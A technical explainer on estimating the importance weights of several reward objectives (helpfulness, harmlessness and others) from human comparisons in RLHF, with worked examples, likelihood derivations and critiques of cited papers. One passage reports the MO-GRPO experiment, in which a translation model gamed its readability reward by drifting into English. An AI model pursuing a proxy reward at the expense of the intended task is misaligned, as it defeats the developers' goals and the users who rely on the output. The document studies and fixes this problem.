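# Estimating the importance weights of several reward objectives from human comparisons

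## Reward models, comparisons and the missing weights

Developers often train a language model on several reward objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An objective is one quality on which people judge a response, and its importance weight is how much it counts in the total score that training is meant to raise. The weights matter because objectives conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a risky request is rarely the most harmless one. Developers can pick the weights by hand or estimate them from the choices people make between responses. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) gives a method for estimating them and a theorem on how far off the result can be. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for fitting a language model to people's preferences.

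### From comparisons to a reward

In a comparison, a person reads two responses from the model to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect these comparisons because writing a numerical reward directly is hard. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trial and error, with behaviour that is very sensitive to mistakes in the numbers.

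The marks then have to become a score. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network itself, that gives each response y a number r(y). The score depends on the prompt too, but both responses answer the same prompt, so the notation can drop it. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

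If y₁ scores 3 and y₂ scores 2, the gap is 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would choose y₁. A gap of 0 gives an even split, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 in 100. Inverting the formula gives the gap as the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), so Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in log-odds.

A developer can't observe P directly and has only people's answers. Maximum likelihood estimates the scores from those answers by choosing the parameter values that make the answers most probable. Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and seven pick the first. If the gap between their scores is d, those answers have probability σ(d)⁷ × (1 − σ(d))³. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to work with and peaks at the same d. This log-likelihood, 7 ln σ(d) + 3 ln(1 − σ(d)), equals −6.93 at d = 0 and −7.27 at d = 2. It reaches its maximum of −6.11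 at d ≈ 0.85, where σ(d) = 0.7. A real reward model has one such term for each of thousands of comparisons, and the fit adjusts the network's parameters instead of a single gap. The same method applies when the unknown parameters are importance weights.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The starting point is the reference policy π_ref, the language model as it stood before preference training. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model seen as a probability distribution over responses.) Training looks for the policy π that maximises

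E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the average reward minus a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, give two reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps responses varied, and it stops the model from chasing high scores at the expense of quality.

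The best policy has a closed form, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If one response scores one unit higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. At low β, small differences in reward, including those that come from the weights, determine almost everything the model does.

### Several objectives, one total

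Multi-objective training fits a separate reward model r_i for each of m objectives, so each response gets a list of scores (r₁, …, r_m), each between 0 and some ceiling B. Xiong and Singh argue that people find narrow judgements, such as which of two essays is clearer, easier than overall ones, such as which is better.

Training still needs one number. Nearly all methods get it from a weighted sum, r(y) = Σ α_i r_i(y), in which the weights α_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and the model offers two responses with these (invented) scores:

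| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: step-by-step instructions | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B: advice to call a locksmith | 1.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

A wins by 1.0 under the first pair of weights, and B wins by 0.5 under the second. The reward gaps, A's score minus B's, are D₁ = 1.5 on helpfulness and D₂ = −1 on harmlessness. The gap in the total is therefore 1.5α₁ − α₂, and A wins only when the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.4. If one response scores higher on both objectives, it wins under any choice of weights.

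A wider family of totals comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many interests into one decision:

r(y) = (Σ α_i r_i(y)^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

The aggregation exponent p sets how strongly low scores reduce the total. At p = 1 the formula is the weighted sum. As p falls, low scores have more effect, and as p → −∞ the total becomes the lowest score, whatever the weights, provided none is zero. With equal weights in the car example, A leads by 2.0 to 1.75 at p = 1, but B leads by 1.71 to 1.5 at p = −1 and by 1.5 to 1 as p → −∞. The two responses tie as p → 0, where the formula becomes a geometric mean.

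The main reason to replace the plain sum is that it lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example in which people compare each response with a reference answer on two properties. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, while another beats it 99% of the time on one and only 45% of the time on the other. The log-odds add up to 4.4 for both responses (2.2 + 2.2 and 4.6 − 0.2), so training on the sum gives no preference to the balanced one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues propose applying ln σ to each score, measured relative to the reference, before adding. This raises the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of about 1.8 (at β = 1).

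Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, object that a weighted sum finds only the parts of the Pareto front that bulge outward. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where improving one objective means giving up some of another. For example, suppose three candidate models have average scores of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). For any weights that sum to 1, one of the two extreme models totals at least 2, while the balanced model totals 1.5 and never wins. Changing p can make the balanced model win.

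### Constants and units

Comparisons leave part of every reward undetermined. Adding 2 to the harmlessness score of every response changes neither the gaps between scores nor the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues point out that the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions fit the data equally well even with infinitely many observations of the same kind.

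In a weighted sum, the constant doesn't change the winner because it raises both totals by the same amount. With p below 1, it can. After the shift, the car responses score (3, 3) and (1.5, 4), so A now wins under the worst-score rule, where B won before. Xiong and Singh deal with this by convention, requiring the average reward under some known policy to equal a fixed constant.

The unit of a reward causes more trouble, since it also affects the weighted sum. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate parameter for how consistently people judge, so their consistency affects the size of the estimated reward. The same problem arises in the logit model of choice used in economics, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-option case. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* multiplies the value of each option by a scale μ and shows that choices identify only the product of μ and the coefficients inside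 that value. Choices become random as μ approaches 0, and people always take the better option as μ grows without limit. Analysts usually set μ to 1, so the estimated coefficients include the scale.

Each objective has its own scale. If 73% of people agree on which of two answers is more helpful and 95% agree on which is more harmless, the helpfulness gap is 1 and the harmlessness gap is about 3. The larger gap means that people are surer about which answer is more harmless, not that harmlessness is three times as important.

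Suppose clearer instructions make the harmlessness judges more consistent, so that every harmlessness gap doubles. At equal weights, the total gap in the car example goes from 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and A loses, though neither the responses nor anyone's values have changed. Restoring the old verdicts would require lowering the harmlessness weight to 1/3 and raising the other weight to 2/3. Giving harmlessness half the weight therefore has no meaning unless the units of both rewards are stated.

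The effect shows up in real training runs. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. They proved that when the developer simply adds the rewards, those with larger variance have more influence on training. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Although nobody had given readability a larger weight, the model learned to avoid hard Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English "translations" scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. When the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation within the group, the model went back to Japanese, and its output for the same sentence scored 0.40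 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation makes the result independent of the original units, so multiplying the reward by ten does not change it. The new unit is the spread of scores among the responses the developer sampled. A weight of 0.5 may therefore mean something different when the reward is normalised over another model's output.

### Where the weights come from

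Most published methods start from weights that somebody, often the developer, supplies. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe hand-set weights as common practice in training on several rewards. Lu and colleagues used typical baselines for a model that solves mathematics problems, with weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 each on conciseness and clarity. They also tried a nearly equal split and one that favoured conciseness and clarity.

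Such weights do not always have the intended effect, even when each reward is normalised first. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often optimises the easy one regardless of the weights. Withholding the easy reward until the hard one passes a threshold worked better than raising the hard one's weight.

A developer who doesn't know the right weights can train models for many different weightings. Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), introduced by Zhou and colleagues in 2023, trains one language model for each of a range of weight vectors. Users then pick a model from the resulting Pareto front. MODPO fits each model directly to the comparisons instead of using reinforcement learning, which needed about three times as much computing.

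Other methods let the user state the weights in the prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, had users set helpfulness and verbosity as coordinates, such as 0.8 and −0.6 for a helpful but terse answer. These weights can be negative, and their squares sum to 1. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use percentages, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They train a single model on many weight vectors and keep shifting the training mix toward the vectors it currently performs worst on.

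*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also takes the user's weights as given, but does not use reward models. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve it, and these directions can conflict. The paper's algorithm, RACO, corrects the combined step when they do. It caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for that objective, so that an objective the user cares little about cannot dominate the correction.

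An optimiser can also set the weights. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) combines single-objective models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its model's weight. If no weights are supplied, its algorithm searches for those that give the best result on the worst-served objective. Lu and colleagues adjust the weights during training and, when they have no user preferences to go on, shift weight toward the objectives whose gradients contribute most to overall improvement. Weights found in these ways describe the training problem. A large weight may mean that an objective lags behind or still has room to improve, but it is not evidence that anyone cares more about that objective.

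Choosing weights is a decision that others may dislike but no data can refute. Estimating them instead assumes that people already weigh the objectives in some proportion α*, that their answers depend on it, and that an estimate α̂ can be closer to α* or further from it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Missing Coefficients*. They write that existing methods can realise a trade-off once they have a weight vector, while users may find it easier to compare outputs than to produce the numbers.

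Their own method puts every reward on a standard scale, then infers the weights from a person's choices. It includes a separate "temperature" for how closely the choices follow the weighted total, so that a careless judge is not mistaken for one with different values. Xiong and Singh infer the weights from how often people name each objective as the one on which two responses differ most, and repeat the estimate during training.

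α* may not always exist. Drago and colleagues let people answer that two options are incomparable, following Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that a person who declines to choose, say between a faster and a safer way of driving, may be entirely rational. Such a person has no exchange rate to report for that pair, but a procedure that forces a choice will fit one anyway. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats incomparability sensibly keeps the log-likelihood to a single peak that a simple search is sure to find. Shen and colleagues, like Xiong and Singh, leave that answer out and assume that each person or group has a weight vector.

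## Fitting weights from the objective people name

Xiong and Singh estimate α* by asking people to also name, for each comparison, the objective on which the two responses differ most. The person then says which response is better on that objective, not which they would choose overall. In the car example, one person might answer "helpfulness, and A is better" and another "harmlessness, and B is better".

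The objective a person names in the first half of the answer is evidence about the weights. The method assumes that a difference looks larger to someone who cares more about the objective. The second half compares the options on that objective alone, and it helps train the objective's reward model. If groups of people have different weights, the method fits each group's weight vector from that group's answers.

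### The model of naming

Let X_i be the absolute size of the reward gap on objective i, regardless of which response it favours. The probability that a person names objective i is

P(I = i) = exp(α_i X_i) / Σ_j exp(α_j X_j),

where I is the reported objective and the sum runs over all m objectives. In the car example the gaps are X₁ = 1.5 on helpfulness and X₂ = 1 on harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted gaps are 1.2 and 0.2, and about 73% of people name helpfulness. With the weights reversed, the weighted gaps are 0.3 and 0.8, and the share falls to 38%.

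In one interpretation of the formula, each person perceives the weighted gap α_i X_i on every objective, plus some random noise, and names the objective with the largest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, here with a standard deviation of about 1.28), this gives exactly the probabilities above. Economists derive the logit model of choice in the same way, with products or travel routes in place of objectives. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the method as a logistic model of which objective people choose to give a preference on.

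Ordinary preference data cannot be used to fit the weights this way because they lack the reported objective. Some datasets record only which response people preferred overall, and fitting weights to them requires a different likelihood. Others contain separate comparisons for each objective, but the developer chose which objective to ask about. If a developer buys 40,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 20,000 on harmlessness, the two-to-one ratio reflects a budget and is not evidence of anyone's priorities. Xiong and Singh write that the method also works offline, using the frequency of each objective in an existing dataset, but this is true only if the people who made the comparisons chose the objective themselves. The paper's experiments do not test the estimator because Xiong and Singh set the weights by hand, at five values from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1).

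### The likelihood and its maximum

Taking the logarithm of the naming probability gives the contribution of one comparison:

ln P(I) = α_I X_I − ln Σ_j exp(α_j X_j).

The log-likelihood is the sum of these terms over all comparisons, and α̂ is the vector in the simplex (the set of permitted weight vectors) that maximizes it. The true gaps are unknown, so Xiong and Singh calculate X_i from the fitted reward models. This makes α̂ a plug-in estimate, and errors in the reward models carry over into the weights.

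Suppose 100 people compare two responses whose gaps on helpfulness and harmlessness both equal 2, and 70 of them name helpfulness. Since α₂ = 1 − α₁, the model gives helpfulness a probability of σ(2α₁ − 2α₂) = σ(4α₁ − 2). The log-likelihood is −69.3 at α₁ = 0.5 and −72.7 at α₁ = 1. It peaks at −61.1, where the predicted share matches the observed one:

σ(4α₁ − 2) = 0.7, so α₁ = 1/2 + ln(0.7/0.3)/4 ≈ 0.71.

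The preprint instead prints the likelihood as a sum of the probabilities P(I), which gives the wrong answer. If p is the probability of naming helpfulness, the sum in this example is 70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p. This increases with p, so the best weight on helpfulness would be 1, and a split of 51 to 49 would give the same result. Lemma D.1 in the appendix uses the sum of logarithms, which is the standard log-likelihood and evidently what Xiong and Singh intend.

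With more objectives the maximum has no simple formula, and a computer has to search for it. The search needs the gradient, the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with each weight. For one comparison, the first term of ln P(I) contributes X_i if the person named objective i and nothing otherwise. The second term subtracts X_i p_i, where p_i is the model's probability for objective i. Together they give

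∂ ln P(I) / ∂α_i = X_i (1{I = i} − p_i),

where 1{I = i} equals 1 if the person named objective i and 0 if not. Naming an objective therefore raises its weight and lowers the others, and the push is stronger when the current weights made that answer unlikely. An objective on which the two responses do not differ has a gradient of zero.

The log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it never curves upward, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. If the weights move in any direction v, so that each α_i changes at the rate v_i, the second derivative of ln P(I) along that direction is −Var(v_I X_I), where Var(v_I X_I) is the variance of v_i X_i when objective i has probability p_i. A variance is never negative, so every comparison contributes a concave term, and a sum of concave terms is concave.

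Projected gradient ascent is a simple way to find the peak. Each step adds a small multiple of the average gradient to the weights. If a step leaves the simplex, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest point on the simplex. To do this, it subtracts the same number from every weight and replaces any negative result with zero, choosing the number so that the final weights sum to 1. For example, if a step ends at (0.9, 0.3, −0.1), subtracting 0.1 gives (0.8, 0.2, −0.2), and the projected weights are (0.8, 0.2, 0).

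In the example with 100 people, the average gradient at equal weights is 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4 for helpfulness and −0.4 for harmlessness. With a step size of 0.5, the helpfulness weight goes from 0.5 to 0.70, then to 0.710 and 0.7115, close to the exact value of 0.7118. These steps stay on the simplex without correction because the two gradients sum to zero.

### Frequency is not weight

Although people name helpfulness 70% of the time, its fitted weight is 0.71 only by coincidence. The same 70% can produce very different weights. With two objectives, if a share f of people name the first, the estimate is

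α₁ = (X₂ + ln(f / (1 − f))) / (X₁ + X₂),

cut off at 0 and 1. For f = 0.7 this gives:

| Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Fitted weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.46 |

In the last row, most people name helpfulness even though it has less than half the weight. The responses differ three times as much on helpfulness, which alone would lead people to name it often.

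A weight of zero also does not mean that people never name the objective. With both gaps equal to 1 and all the weight on helpfulness, the model still predicts that people name harmlessness with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. This happens because the noise has a larger standard deviation than the one remaining weighted gap. With both gaps equal to 5, the probability drops below 1%. A developer who used raw frequencies as weights would therefore give influence to objectives that nobody cares about, especially when the responses are similar.

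These calculations depend on how noisy people's answers are, but the model has no parameter for that noise. Because the weights must sum to 1, when both gaps equal 2 the predicted share of people naming helpfulness must be between 12% and 88%. If 95% of people name it, the estimated weight on helpfulness goes to 1, and the model still predicts only 88%.

The developer can extend the model by multiplying every α_i X_i by a consistency μ, which plays the same role as the temperature in Shen and colleagues' method. In the example with 100 people, μ = 2 gives a helpfulness weight of 0.61 and μ = 0.5 gives 0.92, and both fit the answers perfectly. Comparisons in which the gaps are in different proportions can distinguish the effect of μ from that of the weights. The developer fits coefficients w_i = μα_i that need not sum to 1, takes their sum as μ, and divides each coefficient by μ to get the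 weights. The log-likelihood is still concave in these coefficients.

Fitting the original model also gives a quick check on whether μ = 1 is reasonable. At the maximum of the log-likelihood, the gradient has the same value for every objective with a positive weight, since otherwise moving weight from one to another would improve the fit. That common value is also the slope of the log-likelihood in μ at μ = 1. People name objectives more consistently than the model allows if the value is clearly positive, and less consistently if it is clearly negative.

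### When the answers determine the weights

If the reward gaps are accurate, a single pair of responses can be enough to estimate the weights, provided that many people judge the pair and the two responses differ on every objective. The ratio of the naming frequencies for objectives i and j gives α_i X_i − α_j X_j. With m objectives, there are m − 1 independent equations, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 supplies the last.

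If the two responses in every pair score the same on only one objective, its weight can still be found by subtracting the other weights from 1. If they score the same on two or more objectives, the data determine only the total of those objectives' weights. For example, suppose that helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and that no pair of responses differs in harmlessness or humour. Weights of 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.1 for humour then predict the same answers as weights of 0.1 and 0.3.

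The variance formula proves that the log-likelihood can be flat along the simplex of weights only if at least two objectives never differ in any comparison. It is flat in direction v only if v_i X_i is the same for every objective within each comparison. The entries of v must also sum to zero to keep the weights on the simplex. If all the gaps in some comparison are positive, the entries of v all have the same sign or are all zero, so the zero sum makes them all zero and there is no flat direction. If some gap in a comparison is zero, then every v_i X_i there is zero, and v can't change the weight of any objective that differs in that comparison. A flat direction can therefore change only the weights of objectives that never differ, and it must change at least two because the weights have a fixed sum.

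This can easily happen in practice. If a developer samples prompts about cooking and spreadsheets, hardly any responses will differ in harmlessness or respect for privacy. Small gaps are almost as bad as zero gaps, because the log-likelihood is nearly flat and a precise estimate requires far more answers. The extended model also requires more variety, because a single pair is never enough when μ is unknown.

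The result about one missing objective also relies on a strange prediction. When the gaps are 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the helpfulness weight is 0.71, the model predicts that about 19% of people will name harmlessness, although the responses do not differ on it. Real people would presumably almost all name helpfulness. Fitting the model to their answers would then push the helpfulness weight towards 1, which would imply that nobody cares about harmlessness, even though the comparison gave people no reason to name it. A developer can avoid this by leaving objectives with a gap near zero out of the formula for that comparison. The developer can then no longer infer the weight of an objective on which the responses never differ, but this seems a small loss.

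### Whether people name what matters to them

The method depends on people naming the objective with the largest α_i X_i. But Xiong and Singh describe asking people for the objective "showing the greatest difference", which a person could reasonably take to mean the largest X_i. Someone who thinks harmlessness is far more important than helpfulness could still correctly report that two responses differ mostly in helpfulness.

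Suppose everyone answers in this literal way, with probabilities proportional to exp(X_i). If the gaps are 3 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, the fitted weight on helpfulness is 0.75. If the gaps are reversed, it is 0.25. In both cases the estimate depends on which responses the developer sampled, not on people's values. Over a balanced mixture of pairs, the fitted weights are equal. No amount of naming data would reveal the problem, because when μ is unknown, people who name the most visible difference answer exactly as people with equal weights would.

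Shapira and colleagues describe people choosing the objective on which to give a preference. A person might also choose an objective because it is the easiest to judge, since noticing that one answer is longer or friendlier takes less effort than checking which one is correct.

Asking people directly which difference matters most would make their answers depend on the weights again, but people are not very good at reporting what drives their judgements. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971). In a typical study, people judged many cases that varied on several attributes, and researchers compared the weights estimated by regression from those judgements with the weights people said they used. People tended to overstate the weight of minor attributes and understate the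 weight of the few that influenced their judgements most. If the same happens when they name objectives, the fitted weights will be too equal.

Nisbett and Wilson give a starker example in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers examined four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Similarly, people who must name an objective will name one even if they chose because of something that isn't on the list, such as which response appeared first.

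Even when people know what they value, the weights can depend on how the question is asked. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programmes. One would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Fewer than one in ten gave an answer that implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Lives therefore counted for more when people chose a programme than when they filled in a number. Naming an objective is more like choosing than filling in a number, so it may give extra weight to whichever objective sounds most important, such as safety.

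These experiments make it unsafe to assume, without checking, that naming an objective reveals α*, although none of them involved comparing a language model's responses or asked Xiong and Singh's question. They also suggest that rewording the question cannot fully solve the problem, because a question about the responses may not capture the person's weights, and a question about the person's priorities requires the kind of self-report that these studies found unreliable.

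There are still good reasons to ask people which objective differs most. One is that narrow judgements are easier, which Xiong and Singh offer as motivation but do not measure. This reason applies better to judging the responses on the named objective than to naming it. Saying which response is clearer involves only one objective, but naming the greatest difference means comparing a gap in clarity with a gap in safety, and such comparisons are much of what makes an overall judgement hard.

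A stronger reason is that the objective people name can give information about the weights when their overall choice gives none. If one response is better by 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, its total is higher by 2 under any weights, so the overall choice doesn't help estimate them. But the share of people naming helpfulness can range from 12% to 88% depending on the weights. The extra question also takes little effort to answer, since the person has already read both responses.

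The behavioural assumption is also easy to test. When there are two objectives and each response is better on one of them, the share of people who name helpfulness under the naming model should equal the share who prefer the more helpful response overall under the Bradley–Terry model. In the car example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both shares should be 73%. A developer could ask separate groups of people the two questions before relying on the fitted weights. If 73% name helpfulness but only half would choose the instructions for opening the car, the objectives people name are a poor guide to the weights behind their choices.

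## Fitting weights from overall choices

The more common way to estimate importance weights is to ask people only which response is better, all things considered. Existing preference datasets often supply the answers. The model is

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(τ Σ α_i D_i),

where D_i is the reward gap on objective i, positive when y₁ scores higher and negative when y₂ does. The scale τ measures how consistently people choose, as μ did for naming. In the car example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, raising τ from 1 to 2 raises the share of people who choose the instructions from 73% to 88%, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the share to 62%.

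### Logistic regression on reward gaps

As in the extended naming model, the developer first fits the coefficients w_i = τα_i. This makes the model a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs. The outcome is whether the person chose y₁, and the inputs are the m reward gaps. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (Li and Xu, 2026) points out that the model reduces to logistic regression whenever the total is linear in the unknown parameters.

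The log-likelihood has the same form as when fitting a reward model, and it is concave, as it was for naming. For one comparison, its gradient with respect to w_i is (c − p) D_i, where p is the model's probability for y₁, and c is 1 if the person chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. Each choice therefore raises the coefficients of the objectives on which the chosen response scored higher and lowers those on which it scored lower.

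The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must turn p into 1 − p. A developer who suspects that people favour whichever response appears first can label that response y₁ and add an intercept to measure this bias.

Suppose that many people judge two pairs. In the car pair, with gaps of 1.5 and −1, 88% choose the instructions. In another pair, with gaps of −1 and 2, 31% choose the first response. The log-odds of these shares are about 2 and −0.8, so

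1.5w₁ − w₂ = 2 and −w₁ + 2w₂ = −0.8,

which gives w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4. Their sum is the scale, τ = 2, and dividing by it gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With more pairs than unknowns the equations rarely agree exactly, and maximum likelihood finds the best compromise.

The method comes from economics, where McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) is the classic reference. In a study of commuting, the inputs might be the differences in travel time and fare between two routes. If an extra minute lowers the log-odds of choosing a route by 0.05 and an extra dollar lowers them by 0.25, people value a minute at 20 cents, or an hour at $12. The scale cancels out of that ratio, as it does in w₁/w₂. Market researchers run similar regressions in conjoint analysis, where people choose between products with different attributes and the coefficients are called part-worths.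 Unlike market researchers, who know the price and size of every product, the developer of a language model has only estimates of the rewards.

### The scale and the signs

The scale τ depends on the units of the rewards as well as on the people. If every reward doubled, τ would halve and the weights would stay the same. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) similarly point out in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* that the size of a user's weight vector affects how small a difference between policies the user can notice, but not which policy suits the user best. In training with a KL penalty, however, the size does affect the resulting policy, because using the coefficients w_i in place of the weights has the same effect as dividing β by τ.

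As with naming, leaving the scale out of the model can distort the weights. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) fits weights for a household robot from people's choices between its routes. It requires the weights to sum to 1 and includes no scale, which amounts to assuming τ = 1. If the true helpfulness weight in the car example is 0.8 but τ is 0.5, 62% of people choose the instructions, and fitting with τ = 1 gives a weight of 0.6. The less consistent the judges are, the closer the estimate gets to 0.4, the weight at which the two responses tie. If τ is 2, 88% choose the instructions, which is more than any permitted weight can produce with τ = 1, so the estimate goes to 1.

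A fitted scale is less reliable when people choose almost at random, because all the coefficients are close to zero and dividing by their sum magnifies their errors.

An ordinary logistic regression can produce negative coefficients. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) fitted weights to people's choices between peer reviews, using scores on several aspects of each review. Some weights came out negative, which they judged not sensible, so they constrained the weights to be positive. The constrained fit maximises the same log-likelihood over w_i ≥ 0. Projected gradient ascent is even simpler here than on the simplex, since it only has to replace negative values with zero after each step.

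Whether to constrain the coefficients to be nonnegative depends on why a coefficient is negative. If the cause is noise, the constraint adds correct information. But the coefficient may also be negative because people dislike what the reward model measures. For example, a score for detail may rise with length when the responses are already too long. Forcing that coefficient to zero would hide a badly defined objective. It's worth fitting the model without the constraint first and re-examining any objective whose coefficient is several standard errors below zero.

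The fit can also fail to give finite coefficients. If everyone who sees the car pair chooses the instructions, scaling up any coefficients with 1.5w₁ > w₂ always improves the fit, so the likelihood has no maximum. The answers show only that the helpfulness weight exceeds 0.4. This problem, called separation, is most likely when a developer fits one person's weights from a handful of choices. Li and Xu list several remedies, including a limit on the coefficients, a penalty on large ones and a Bayesian prior. Each gives a finite estimate, but in directions where the answers set no limit, the estimate's size depends mainly on the remedy. Collecting more comparisons is a better solution. Li and Xu prove that above a certain number, which depends on the pairs, a finite estimate exists with high probability.

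### Objectives that rise and fall together

The Fisher information matrix shows how precisely the choices determine the weights. For the weights at a known scale, it is

Σ p(1 − p) τ² D Dᵀ,

where the sum runs over the comparisons, D is the column of m reward gaps, and D Dᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is D_i D_j. The matrix gives the curvature of the log-likelihood, and a sharper peak means a more precise estimate. With many comparisons, its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates. (For the coefficients w_i, the formula is the same without τ².)

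The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when people split evenly, and falls to about 0.01 when 99% of them agree. The information about an error in the weights along direction v is Σ p(1 − p) τ² (Σ v_i D_i)². If Σ v_i D_i is zero in every comparison, moving the weights along v changes no prediction, so no number of answers can reveal the error. Li and Xu prove that the choice probabilities determine the parameters uniquely exactly when no such direction exists.

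Near misses are more common. Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and detail, and more detailed responses are usually more helpful. In half of the pairs the better response leads by 1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on detail, and in the other half it leads by 0.9 and 1. Both true coefficients are 0.5, so τ = 1 and about 72% of people choose the better response. After 1,000 comparisons, the estimates have these standard errors:

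| Quantity | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ + w₂ | 1 | 0.07 |
| w₁ − w₂ | 0 | 1.41 |
| w₁ alone | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The choices determine the sum of the two coefficients well but provide almost no information about how it is split between them. Moving 0.1 from one coefficient to the other changes the log-odds in each pair by only 0.01, which is far too little to detect. Reducing the standard error of the helpfulness weight to 0.05 would take about 200,000 comparisons.

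In nearly half of such samples, one of the two coefficients is negative. An unconstrained fit might give 1.3 for helpfulness and −0.3 for detail. The constrained fit would give about 1 and 0, and a developer could wrongly conclude that nobody cares about detail. Setting the −0.3 to zero without refitting would leave helpfulness at 1.3, which overstates its influence relative to any third objective in the model.

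Adding different pairs helps much more than collecting more answers on the original ones. If the developer adds 100 comparisons in which one response leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on detail, the standard error of the helpfulness weight falls from 0.71 to 0.10. Each of these comparisons gives as much information about the split between the two weights as about 500 of the original ones.

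The split would not matter if the two objectives rose and fell together in every response the model could ever give. Shao and colleagues use a similar fact to prove a bound on the loss in value from acting on the estimated weights, even when those weights are far off. Their algorithm searches all available policies for large differences in each direction, so if it estimates a direction badly, no policy can go far in that direction. A sample of a language model's responses can't guarantee this, because it shows only how the model behaves before training. A model trained with all the weight on detail may learn to write long answers that help nobody, and then the two objectives no longer rise and fall together.

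### Overall choices compared with named objectives

With two objectives and τ = 1, it is easy to work out how much each kind of answer reveals. Let α be the weight on objective 1, and suppose that y₁ is better by X₁ on objective 1 while y₂ is better by X₂ on objective 2. The signed gaps are D₁ = X₁ and D₂ = −X₂, so

P(choose y₁) = σ(αX₁ − (1 − α)X₂).

For the same pair, the naming model gives

P(name objective 1) = e^(αX₁) / (e^(αX₁) + e^((1−α)X₂)) = σ(αX₁ − (1 − α)X₂),

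where the last step divides the top and bottom by e^(αX₁). The two probabilities are the same function of α, so equal numbers of either answer estimate the weight equally well. If p is this shared probability, each answer carries information p(1 − p)(X₁ + X₂)².

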